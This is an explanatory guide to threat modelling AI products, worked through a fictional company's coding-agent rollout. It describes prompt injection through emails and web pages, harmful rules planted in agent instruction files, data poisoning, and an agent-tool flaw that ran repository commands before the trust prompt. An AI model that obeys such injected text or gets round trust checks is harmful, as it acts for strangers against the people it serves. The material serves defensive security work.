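# Threat Modelling for AI Systems: Insiders, Suppliers and Repository Access

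## What threat modelling is, and what an AI product is made of

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and what to do about it. Engineers prefer to do it during design, when flaws are easier to fix than in a running product. The result is a threat model, a written account of the system, the adversaries considered, how they could cause harm and the chosen responses. Much of the vocabulary comes from Microsoft, whose staff developed the practice from about 1999 onwards.

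Security engineers distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, words that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) defined a threat as any event, malicious or not, that could have an undesirable effect on a system. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the event possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. If a company keeps customer files on an unencrypted laptop, the exposure of those files is the threat, the missing encryption is the vulnerability, and stealing the laptop to read the files is the attack. Because threats include accidents, a threat model should cover careless employees as well as thieves.

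### The four questions

Most current practice follows four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. The wording comes from Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. Shostack (2024) writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that he refined the questions between 2006 and 2014. In 2008 he described a five-stage process in an article and four steps in a talk, and the modern version first appeared in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, now sorts its collection of techniques by the question each one helps answer.

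Shostack asks what a team is "working on" rather than "building" because "building" brings in everything the team has already finished, and finished parts take a lot of work to change. He asks "What can go wrong?" rather than "What are the threats?" so that an executive or an intern can answer without knowing security jargon.

For the question of what to do, Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Fernhill, a fictional company, sells online shops an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Fernhill could mitigate the risk of fraudulent refunds by capping the amount, eliminate it by removing the refund feature, accept it if the sums are small, or transfer it to an insurer. Shostack would end the exercise once the team has recorded its decisions as tasks. He argues that teams that also count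 the repair work as threat modelling come to see the practice as slow and heavy.

The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and efficient, and he suggests asking participants if they would do it again and recommend it to colleagues. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners including Shostack, changes "good" to "good enough". He finds this wording useful for beginners but less suited to judging the work over several years.

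### Drawing the system

Teams usually answer the opening question with a picture, most often a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, sets out the symbols. A circle is a process (a running program), two parallel lines are a data store, such as a file or database, and an arrow is data in motion. A rectangle is an "interactor", a person or outside system at the edge of the picture. In Fernhill's diagram, the customer is a rectangle, the assistant is a circle and the order database is a pair of lines. Four arrows show the customer's email, the assistant's reply, its request to the database and the records that come back.

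A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parts with different levels of trust. Fernhill would draw one between the customer and the assistant, since anybody can write an email. Hernan and colleagues call boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram. Trust always depends on the task, and their example is a dentist, whom you trust with your teeth but probably not with your car's spark plugs.

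Their worked example shows how drawing a system can reveal what a written brief leaves out. An invented company, Fabrikam, wants to collect accounting files from its sales staff and produce weekly reports. In the initial diagram, data enters the analysis database but nobody reads it, because the customer had not mentioned any readers. Anyone who reads the sales figures can also leak them, so the diagram has to include a reader. The revised diagram also reduces the sales staff's laptops to plain rectangles outside the boundary. An attacker who controls a laptop does not have to run Fabrikam's software on it, so the server's designers cannot rely on anything that software does.

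### Six kinds of threat

Once a team has a diagram, it can work through a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it in an internal Microsoft journal, and Shostack writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that their paper was not public for more than a decade. Hernan and colleagues pair each kind of threat with the security property that guards against it. The examples below are Fernhill's.

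| Threat | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger signs in with a shop owner's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody alters an order record so that a refund goes to the wrong account |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee deletes a file and can deny it, because Fernhill keeps no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One shop reads the emails of another shop's customers |
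| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk mail stops the assistant from answering real customers |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A support clerk's account acquires an administrator's rights |

The team then goes through the diagram one element at a time. According to Hernan and colleagues, all six threats apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. Fernhill's diagram therefore yields 23 items: six for the assistant, two for the customer, three for the database and twelve for the four arrows. The numbers grow quickly. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security-testing blog Embrace The Red, describes a hobby project for which Microsoft's free modelling tool proposed 96 threats, many of them repetitive.

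Kohnfelder and Garg left the rogue administrator out of the six categories and covered it under the heading "Beyond the basic threats". Administrators had such wide powers over Microsoft's products that the products could do very little to defend against a rogue one, and Kohnfelder and Garg assigned the problem mainly to the customer's policies and procedures. Hernan and colleagues included insiders in the analysis itself, noting that someone attacking the sales database might need access to it for their job.

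### Attack trees

STRIDE begins with the parts of a system, whereas an attack tree begins with the adversary's goal and works backwards. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the goal of opening a safe at the top of its example and four ways to do it beneath: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Each can branch again. To learn the combination, a thief might find it written down or get it from the owner, for example by bribery.

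An attacker needs only one branch of an OR node, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. An AND node requires every branch, so its cost is the sum of theirs. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the thief has to listen in and get the owner to say the numbers aloud. Working out the costs from the leaves upwards gives the cost of the cheapest attack on the whole system.

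A team can also use a tree with prices on it to test a defence before paying for it. In one version of Schneier's example, with made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the safe's owner pays that person better, so that the bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest attack is then to hire thugs to make threats, which Schneier prices at $60,000. The defence adds $60,000 to the price of the bribe but only $40,000 to the price of the cheapest attack, because a thief can change methods. Schneier adds that the tree is useful only alongside some knowledge of the attackers, because bored graduate students will rarely resort to blackmail, while organised criminals may. An attack path is a single chain of steps from an adversary's starting access to the thing they want.

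### How code travels from repository to release

Many of the attack paths that matter to a software company run through the systems it uses to publish its product. Suppose a Fernhill engineer wants to change the wording of refund notices. The code is kept in a repository, a shared store of the project's files and their history, and permissions control who can read or change it. She starts by making a branch. GitHub, a widely used repository host, defines a branch in *About repositories* as a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version untouched.

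When her change is ready, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her branch into the main one. A colleague reviews it line by line, and automated checks test it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, she merges the change once the reviews and required checks are complete. Branch protection rules can make her wait by blocking changes to a chosen branch until conditions such as a review or a passing test are met. GitHub's *Repositories documentation* describes these rules as optional, so a repository may have none, in which case nothing forces her to wait.

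The automated part is a workflow, which GitHub defines as a configurable process that starts on a schedule, when somebody launches it by hand, or in response to an event such as a new pull request. A file in the repository describes what the workflow does, so the instructions for building and releasing a product are stored alongside its code. The workflow runs on a machine called a runner. Each step may be one of the company's own scripts or an "action", a ready-made component that outsiders often write and share.

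A workflow has to prove its identity to other services before it can publish anything, and it does this with secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens. On GitHub a workflow can read a secret only if its file explicitly includes that secret. GitHub's *Secrets* advises granting each credential only the permissions it needs, and describes a setting that withholds certain secrets from a job until a named person approves. GitHub also blanks out secrets in a workflow's logs, but this can fail when a program has transformed the value.

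Finished software usually goes last to a package registry, a public or private service from which other people's computers download it. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, gives npm and DockerHub as examples. Fernhill publishes a small package through a registry for shops to install on their websites, and its own build uses registries to download packages that strangers wrote.

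### What an AI product adds

An AI product has all of this and several more components. Training data consists of the examples a model learns from; Fernhill trained an openly available model further on past support conversations. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights has a copy of the model. A system prompt is text the developer puts before every conversation to set the model's role and rules. Evaluations are tests of how the model behaves. Fernhill checks the results before it releases a new version, so someone who could alter the tests could get a bad model approved. Fernhill's assistant is an AI agent, which is a model that can act through tools. Its tools are the order lookup and the refund function.

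These components are stored in different places. A system prompt is short and often sits in the repository, where it goes through the same review as code. Weights are usually too large for the repository, so they go into separate storage, which staff and workflows access with their own credentials.

The blog post from Embrace The Red gives an example of a threat model that covers some of them. The system was an image classifier that recognises husky dogs, and its assets included the training images, the stored model file, the notebook containing the training code, and several keys. The author accepted the risk that somebody might read the model file, because he would have published it himself if not for a limit on upload size. He judged the protection against somebody modifying the file weak, and found none against a person who changed it and then denied having done so. A company that had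 spent its budget on training would be unlikely to accept the theft of its weights. How serious a threat is depends on what the owner stands to lose, so Fernhill cannot reuse another project's ranking of threats.

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a harmless case by Riley Goodside. A model was told to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence asked for a joke phrase instead, and the model produced the joke. The text need not come from the person using the model. Willison credits Kai Greshake and his team with the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page. Every email that Fernhill's assistant opens could contain such instructions. In an interview with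 the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison said the weakness is in the applications that developers build on top of models, which combine the developer's instructions with a stranger's text.

### Where the three routes meet

Insiders, suppliers and repository access are all routes by which somebody ends up holding a permission meant for another purpose. SLSA lists real cases. A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, had repository access to write code and used it to push a change that redirected cryptocurrency to himself. Customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, installed its releases to run their networks. Attackers compromised the company's build platform and inserted malicious behaviour into each build, which gave them the access customers had meant for SolarWinds. At Codecov, which makes tools for testing code, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload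 a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded directly. Fernhill's release workflow holds a token for publishing its package to shops, so anyone who can change what the workflow does can also publish to the shops.

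## Setting the scope and running the sessions

Companies usually start threat modelling after a change, such as a new product, a new supplier or wider permissions for an AI agent. An incident can also prompt it, and some companies are legally required to do it. At Fernhill, the engineers want a coding agent (an AI agent that edits software) to write directly to the repository. The repository's release workflow holds the token for publishing to shops, so the head of security asks for a threat model before she agrees.

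*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers ask for most threat modelling exercises. The study is based on interviews with 13 security staff at seven large organisations in sectors such as finance and transport. Some of these organisations required a threat model for sensitive applications, but most relied on persuasion, because developers who have to take part tend to treat the work as form-filling. Interviewees agreed that teams should start early and repeat the exercise as the system changes, but most teams did it once. Security staff were often working through a backlog of applications already in use, where a design flaw is hard to fix. One early exercise took place while the organisation was still choosing what to buy, and participants credited it with later preventing a ransomware attack.

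The change that prompted the exercise also helps limit its scope. Fernhill includes the repository, its workflows and everything the workflows' credentials can reach. It excludes the emails that customers send to the assistant, and records the exclusion.

### Who attends

A typical session in the Dutch organisations included the developers, the product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. Testers and operations staff seldom came, mostly for lack of time. Two interviewees wanted to include incident responders, who know which weaknesses attackers actually use, but responders rarely had time either.

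Fernhill invites a facilitator and five other people, each of whom knows something the rest do not.

| Person responsible for | What they can tell the others |
|---|---|
| The model | Where the weights are stored and who can copy them |
| The data | Who can add or alter training examples |
| The build system | What each workflow does and which secrets it can read |
| Identity management | Which accounts exist, including those of people who have changed jobs |
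| The product | What a shop would lose, and which risks the company can accept |

### Preparation and order of the sessions

Before anybody meets, the facilitator draws a rough diagram. Verreydt and colleagues heard that architectural documents were almost never up to date, and one interviewee thought correcting them at the start of a session was a waste of time. Fernhill's facilitator therefore works from the systems themselves. The build engineer sends her a list of workflows and their secrets, and the identity manager sends a list of accounts that can write to the repository. She does not count on anybody reading material in advance, because the Dutch facilitators doubted that their teams did.

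The opening session lasts an hour. The facilitator explains the method, and the group agrees the scope and corrects the diagram. Dutch facilitators' explanations ranged from two or three slides to about 45 minutes, and Fernhill uses the shorter version. In the next session, which lasts two hours, the group looks for threats. It stops when it has covered every element, or earlier if nobody has anything new to add. A few days later, after the build engineer has checked the uncertain facts, the group meets for another hour to choose a response to each threat and a person to carry it out.

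Six people working for four hours spend 24 person-hours. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen found in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that student teams spent an average of about 25 person-hours on diagrams with about 14 elements. About half of that time went on writing down the threats, which is a good reason to keep the written part short. Fernhill ends up with the corrected diagram, a list of assumptions and a threat register.

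### The threat register

A threat register is a list with one row for each threat. The entries in Embrace The Red's husky project had a category, a description, the state of the mitigation and an idea for testing it. The author advised keeping them in a bug tracker so the team could review its decisions later. Fernhill adds fields for who could cause the threat and who will deal with it. Here is one row, with its fields listed vertically to fit the page.

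| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 7 |
| Threat | Somebody changes the release workflow so that it publishes an altered package |
| Who could cause it | An engineer, an outsider using an engineer's account, or the coding agent |
| Asset | The publishing token |
| Category | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Harm | Altered code runs on the shops' websites |
| Existing control | A colleague must review changes to the main branch |
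| Gap | The workflow can also run from branches that nobody has reviewed |
| Response | Mitigate: withhold the token until a named person approves the release |
| Owner | The build engineer |
| Due | Before the coding agent can write to the repository |
| Test | Start a release from an unreviewed branch and confirm that it waits for approval |
| Reopen when | The release workflow or the package registry changes |

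The "threat" and "gap" fields have to be specific enough for a colleague to check. In the industrial case study *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats. None was wrong, but 15 lacked either an attack scenario or a weakness that would allow the attack, so nobody could have acted on them.

### Assets, adversaries or architecture

A team can begin with the architecture, as STRIDE does. Going through every element makes people examine components they would not have thought of as targets, such as the runner. However, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes architecture-centred methods as needing a lot of manual effort and expert knowledge. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for cloud-based and decentralised organisations, adds that STRIDE's categories do not cover who the actor is or whether the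 action was authorised. This is a serious gap for insider threats, because an insider may do harm using only permissions the company gave them.

A diagram can include an AI model, but the standard threat categories need to be supplemented. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applied STRIDE to a healthcare system built on a language model and drew eight trust boundaries, including separate ones for interaction with the model, model management and data logging. It also used MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, and OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications to find threats. It sorted the threats into conventional attacks on infrastructure, attacks on the model itself, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection.

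Starting from assets means first asking what the company could not bear to lose. Researchers who adapt threat modelling to AI often choose this route. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* summarises work by Mauri and Damiani, who listed the assets at each stage of a model's life, from data collection through training to deployment, and worked out how each could fail. *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023) also identifies assets before threats. A list of assets would include training data and old copies of the weights, which a diagram of the running product can easily leave out. The weakness is that people list what they value, so Fernhill's team would certainly list the weights but might forget the script that copies them to a backup.

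A team that starts from adversaries asks who would attack and how they usually work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* uses a catalogue of techniques from real attacks to decide which threats to critical components matter most. This keeps a team from spending time on attacks that nobody would bother with. One of the Dutch interviewees complained that many people never discuss the attacker at all. But a catalogue of past attacks is less useful for a component as new as a coding agent, and the approach may overlook careless employees because they are not adversaries in the usual sense.

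*Finding Security Threats That Matter* compares a team using STRIDE with one using eSTRIDE, a variant that directs attention to the gravest risks first. The teams produced almost the same number of adequately described threats, 12 with STRIDE and 13 with eSTRIDE, but eight of the eSTRIDE team's threats were high priority, compared with four of the STRIDE team's. With only one team per method, the difference could easily be due to the people. Still, a short list of assets looks like the best place to begin for a system that contains a model. Fernhill lists the publishing token, the weights and the training data, draws the architecture around them, and uses what it knows of likely adversaries to decide which threats can wait.

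### How many threats people find

The best measurements come from Scandariato and colleagues, who taught STRIDE to 57 master's students over three years and asked them, in teams, to analyse a newspaper publisher's online system. Two of the researchers then marked the reports. In the first two years the teams found 1.8 correct threats for each person-hour spent looking, or 0.9 when time spent writing the report was included. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.81, but recall, the share of existing threats that the teams found, was only 0.36. In the third year the students analysed a version with login and access controls, and their diagrams grew from about 14 elements to 47. They found 0.5 threats an hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

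"Existing threats" here means the applicable items in Microsoft's published catalogue. Some of the attacks a team missed might never happen, and teams got no credit for threats the catalogue lacked. Worryingly, the students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats. Inexperience does not easily explain the results, because these students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most.

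Students made more mistakes in a later experiment. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, analyse a home monitoring system. Pairs who worked through the diagram element by element found 2.5 correct threats an hour, with a precision of 0.40. Pairs who examined each interaction between elements found 3.57, with a precision of 0.43. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. These rates are per pair, so the rate per person is about half. In the original experiment, 110 students in larger teams reached precisions of 0.62 and 0.58.

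Marking explains part of the gap between these figures and the 0.81 reported by Scandariato and colleagues. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if its description was missing, and one pair handed in 63 wrong entries. Their students also had about two hours, whereas the earlier teams had ten days. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

Students in both of Mbaka and Tuma's groups found few repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats, averaging about two per team. The original experiment showed the same pattern. An employee's unlogged change and a repository permission that leads to the publishing token both belong in these categories. Fernhill would probably miss them in a general brainstorm, so the facilitator sets aside half an hour for each category.

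### What happens to the recommendations

New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems, tried threat modelling in 2017. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues describe giving an hour's class to 25 of its staff, none of whom had used threat modelling at work before. Each then spent an hour in an individual session applying the method to their own job. They started from the organisation's long-term objective, listed the assets that supported it and identified the one that all the others depended on. The analysis took just under 37 minutes on average, and together the staff proposed 147 defensive measures. The staff judged 33% of these to be new and another 31% to be improvements on existing measures. Two senior leaders thought that 16 of the 25 plans were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

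After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had put at least one measure into practice. By 120 days the organisation had introduced eight new kinds of control. A second login step on some accounts stopped attempts to take over five privileged ones. The organisation also put 1,331 new sensors on previously unmonitored computers, which detected 541 intrusion attempts. In a one-day trial, outside researchers found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

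These results are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the organisation might have bought the sensors anyway. The participants were volunteers, and their own leaders judged their plans. A second login step is also standard advice, but Stevens and colleagues answer that the organisation already followed the required standards and had still not introduced one for those accounts, which is a fair point in favour of the exercise.

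The organisations that Verreydt and colleagues visited had less evidence of results. Follow-up was mostly left to each team and depended on whether the product owner thought it important. Interviewees could not measure whether the practice improved security, and one called it an article of faith, saying "we are part of the threat modeling church". In New York, six participants put the urgent tasks up on a wall in the main meeting room and worked through them in two-week periods, which may account for much of the difference.

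### Drafts from language models

Since people overlook so many threats, it is natural to ask a language model for a draft, and several tools do this. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) presents one that gives a model threat catalogues, design documents and earlier threat models, then checks the quality of the result. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write attack trees, which used to require an expert.

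It is harder to know how good the drafts are. ThreMoLIA's developers noted that there was no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, and their own results were preliminary. Researchers usually compare a draft with an expert's reference model, but the expert may also have missed things. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes running the tools on applications with known vulnerabilities instead. That would give a firmer count of what a draft misses, though only for the kinds of flaw those applications contain.

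*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), one of the more direct tests, had general models and models adapted to telecommunications and cybersecurity sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not by enough to be reliable. Some answers were invalid. Putting a threat into one of six categories is much easier than finding it, so a model that cannot sort threats reliably should not be trusted to produce a complete list of them.

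Someone still has to decide which of the proposed threats are real. The registered report *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), which sets out an experiment on whether diagrams and language models help with that decision, notes that earlier studies of threat analysis had not looked at how to support it. Developers also don't learn to think about what could go wrong by reading a finished draft. Many of the Dutch interviewees valued the discussion more than the document because it taught developers to do this. One of them had also noticed that teams tend to repeat whatever examples they have been shown. Fernhill therefore asks a model for a draft only after its own session on threats, and treats any threats the model adds as questions for the final meeting.

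### How exercises fail

The most common mistake is to take on too much. The Dutch interviewees found that teams that start too late face too large a scope, and that people lose interest when a session drags on. When the scope is too large, the register has many entries for the elements the group discussed first and hardly any for the rest. Fernhill's facilitator can check this by counting the entries for each element. If the group has run out of time, she should split the diagram and book another session, because rushing the rest will produce vague entries.

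When no build engineer attends, the diagram shows customers, the assistant and the order database but no workflow, runner or package registry, and nobody is sure how a release reaches the shops. Participants cannot find threats to a system they do not know exists, so the remedy is to postpone the session until a build engineer can come.

A register that nobody owns is harder to spot, since it may look complete. Its "owner" column lists team names or "security", and the due dates have passed. One Dutch interviewee thought that assuming another team would deal with a problem did more harm than any inconsistency in the diagrams. Another sign is that, months later, outside testers trying to break into the system report threats that were already in the register. Fernhill puts one person's name on each row, and the head of security will not give the coding agent write access until the build engineer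 has closed number 7.

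## Listing the assets and drawing the system

Sixty people work at Fernhill. Six platform engineers run the servers and the release process, 30 product engineers build the application, 14 researchers train and test the models, and 10 contractors write the help pages. The company has four repositories, for the application, training, documentation and infrastructure. The engineers want the coding agent to work in the application repository. Only platform engineers can write to the infrastructure repository, which holds the code that sets up servers and permissions. Only contractors can write to the documentation repository. One store holds the model weights, and one token gives permission to publish the package that shops install.

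An AI triage agent already works in the application repository. It reads issues, which are bug reports and requests that any member of the public can open, and sorts them for the engineers. The agent is separate from the assistant that answers customers' emails.

### The inventory

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires companies to keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. For each asset, Fernhill's team asks what would happen if somebody copied it, changed it without anyone noticing, or destroyed it.

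In the asset list, a checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a training run saves partway through so that the run can resume after a crash. A manifest lists the files in a dataset and their sources. It usually also includes a fingerprint for each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the file does. A pass threshold is the score a model must reach in an evaluation before release. Agent configuration covers the settings that control which tools an agent has and which commands it can run without asking.

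| Asset | Theft | Silent change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Somebody else has the model for good | The assistant behaves differently, perhaps only for certain emails | Fernhill restores a copy or trains again |
| Checkpoints | A late one is nearly as good as the finished model | Training resumes from an altered model | An interrupted run starts again from the beginning |
| Training data | Customers' messages leak | The next model learns something nobody intended | Fernhill cannot retrain |
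| Data manifests | An outsider learns where the data came from | Altered examples pass as the originals | Nobody can tell which data a model learned from |
| System prompt | Little harm, unless it contains a secret | The assistant follows different rules | Engineers recover it from the repository's history |
| Evaluation sets and thresholds | Somebody can prepare a model to pass | A bad model passes | Researchers cannot compare new models with old ones |
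| Agent configuration | An outsider learns which tools the agent has | The agent stops asking before it acts | The agent stops, or runs on default settings |
| Tool credentials | A thief reads orders or issues refunds | The assistant can reach data it does not need | The assistant cannot look up orders |
| Publishing token | A thief publishes to the shops | A replacement token covers more packages, so a later theft does more damage | Releases wait for a new token |
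| Logs | Customers' messages leak | Somebody hides their actions or makes them look like a colleague's | Nobody can reconstruct an incident |

Theft is easy to miss because the original stays where it was. A thief who copied Fernhill's weights might get customers' messages as well as the extra training on support conversations. Brauchler (2024) warns in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that a model trained on poorly anonymised records may be able to reproduce them. The extra training is all the thief would otherwise gain, so the weights can look less valuable than most. Checkpoints carry the same risk, and there are more of them. A run that saves one every hour for a day leaves 24, which researchers may treat as scratch files.

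A reviewer can find a silent change to a prompt by reading it, but nobody can spot a change to the weights by reading millions of numbers, so a company has to compare fingerprints. ETSI requires developers to release fingerprints for any model components they share. It also recommends recording the source and date of public training data, on the grounds that developers are likely to discover poisoned data (examples planted to change what a model learns) only after training, if at all. A matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the fingerprint. A researcher who can edit both the data and the manifest can alter an example and update its entry to match, so Fernhill notes beside each manifest who can change both.

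The system prompt can be more sensitive than it seems, depending on what developers put in it. Brauchler describes prompts that contain passwords or keys, which a user may be able to get the model to repeat. Such prompts belong in the credentials row. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), on agents that run computer systems, lists credentials "reachable from the agent or its tools", a wider set than those deliberately given to the agent. The paper also includes the agent's memory, meaning the notes it keeps between tasks, because a false note could mislead the agent later.

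Some assets are abilities rather than files. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) counts the overseers' understanding of the system and their power to intervene in it as assets. At Fernhill, that means listing the switch that turns refunds off. To check for other gaps, the team can use the five layers in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025): data, software, storage, system and network. Most of Fernhill's entries belong to the data layer. Going through the storage layer should prompt the team to ask about backups.

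### Sorting the files by what they change

The team also has to decide which files in the repositories matter most. Fernhill sorts them by what happens when somebody changes one, rather than assuming that programs matter more than text.

| Files | What a change affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow files | What a runner does and which secrets it reads | A new step sends the release to a different registry |
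| Infrastructure code | Which servers, accounts and permissions exist | One line gives an account access to the weight store |
| Dependency lists | Which outside packages the build downloads | A new version number brings in code nobody at Fernhill has read |
| Training configuration | Which data the next model learns from, and how | A changed folder name adds unfiltered conversations |
| Prompts | The rules the assistant follows with customers | The refund limit goes from $30 to $300 |
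| Instruction files | How coding agents build, test and edit the code | A new rule makes agents skip a test |

The last three groups can change what the system does as much as code can, even though they look like notes or settings. Ordinary software separates instructions from the data they work on. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no such division, because instructions are a form of data and data often contains instructions. The extra zero in the refund limit could cost Fernhill as much as a mistake in the payment code. It does much less damage if the refund function enforces its own limit, which is a good reason to put the limit there.

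Instruction files are the newest group. They are text files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, in which developers describe how a coding agent should work in the repository. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 public repositories to which coding agents had submitted changes, and found such files in 66.2% of the more popular ones and 50.2% of the less popular ones. Some repositories have several. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found that 16.1% gave different guidance.

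Agents tend to follow these files even when the files are wrong, so a harmful rule will often work. In an experiment by Xu and Wu, which *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Adding one sentence largely fixed the problem. But a company cannot count on a protective rule. In a separate test cited in the same paper, agents complied with 67% of rules when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88.3% when checks outside the model enforced them.

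### Why text gets lighter review

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in public repositories. In about 72% of them, nobody evaluated the instruction change in a comment. In 33%, reviewers commented only on other parts of the pull request. The second figure is more telling because these reviewers were already looking at the proposal. The sample covers only projects with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and pull requests with at least one outside comment. Because it leaves out pull requests that nobody commented on, the true share without review may be higher. A company that requires reviews might do better.

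Part of the explanation is that compilers and automated tests reject a lot of faulty code before a person sees it, and nothing similar exists for written instructions. In addition, 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, so reviewers had to divide their attention. Two-thirds only added new instructions, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare them with.

Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents the whole repository and asked them to review 446 of the pull requests. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. Of 38 security concerns, no agent caught more than one. An agent got credit only if a judge found a passage in its review making the same point as a human reviewer, so the agents may have made other valid points that did not count. Still, in a comparable test on ordinary code, single tools found 20% to 32% of human concerns.

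For prompts, the evidence is older and less direct. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 public repositories. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the commit message, the note saved with each change, and some of those messages said little more than "Update prompts". A reviewer who relied on commit messages would miss most of the changes. Neither study covers training configuration. A training run will stop if its configuration names a folder that does not exist, but it will run to the end if the folder contains the wrong data.

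Agent configuration can belong to several groups at once. A settings file that names a tool is a dependency list, and it is also a permission list if it lets the agent run commands without asking. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) checked 2,660 public repositories with agent configuration. In 409 of them (15.4%), the files named a tool package without fixing its version, so that a later installation could bring in different code, or approved a broad range of commands in advance. The researchers did not test whether anyone had been harmed, and they withdrew 62 findings after learning that Claude Code still asks before running some of the commands their scanner had flagged. Reviewers therefore need to know how each tool applies its settings.

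They also need to know when the settings take effect. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a repository's settings run commands before the program asked whether the user trusted that repository. That prompt was meant to be the trust boundary.

### Drawing the system

Fernhill's new diagram has four circles: the customer assistant, the triage agent, the release workflow and the training run. Pairs of lines stand for the four repositories, the training data, the weight store and the order database. Customers, shops, the public and the package registry are rectangles. One chain of data arrows goes from the training data through the training run and the weight store to the assistant. Another goes from the application repository through the release workflow and the registry to the shops.

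Shostack reviewed Microsoft's advice on machine learning in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Microsoft asked teams whether they trained on material supplied by users, which he thought amounted to asking whether they had included the training data in their diagram. He also showed that drawing a system can correct a description of an attack. In Microsoft's example, an attacker supposedly needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads it. Shostack drew the system and saw that the attacker would need permission to put the altered image back into the clinic's store.

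*Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, a later post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, uses two diagrams to separate threats to a model, such as theft or prompt injection, from threats that come from it, such as somebody using it to write a phishing email. The other three diagrams differ mainly in where the training data comes from. One shows Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter. Shostack doubts that this diagram accurately shows how Tay learned, but its point is that there is no step for checking the quality of the data. Fernhill trains on conversations that customers wrote, so its diagram needs a checking step between the emails and the training data. If that step is missing, the team adds a row to the threat register.

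### Authority and text

Data-flow arrows show where information goes, but a diagram of an AI agent also needs arrows for what the agent can do and whose text it reads. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping one record of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another of where content came from and where it can go. Both records matter when an agent uses a tool, because somebody has to decide whether the text that prompted the action should be able to use that authority.

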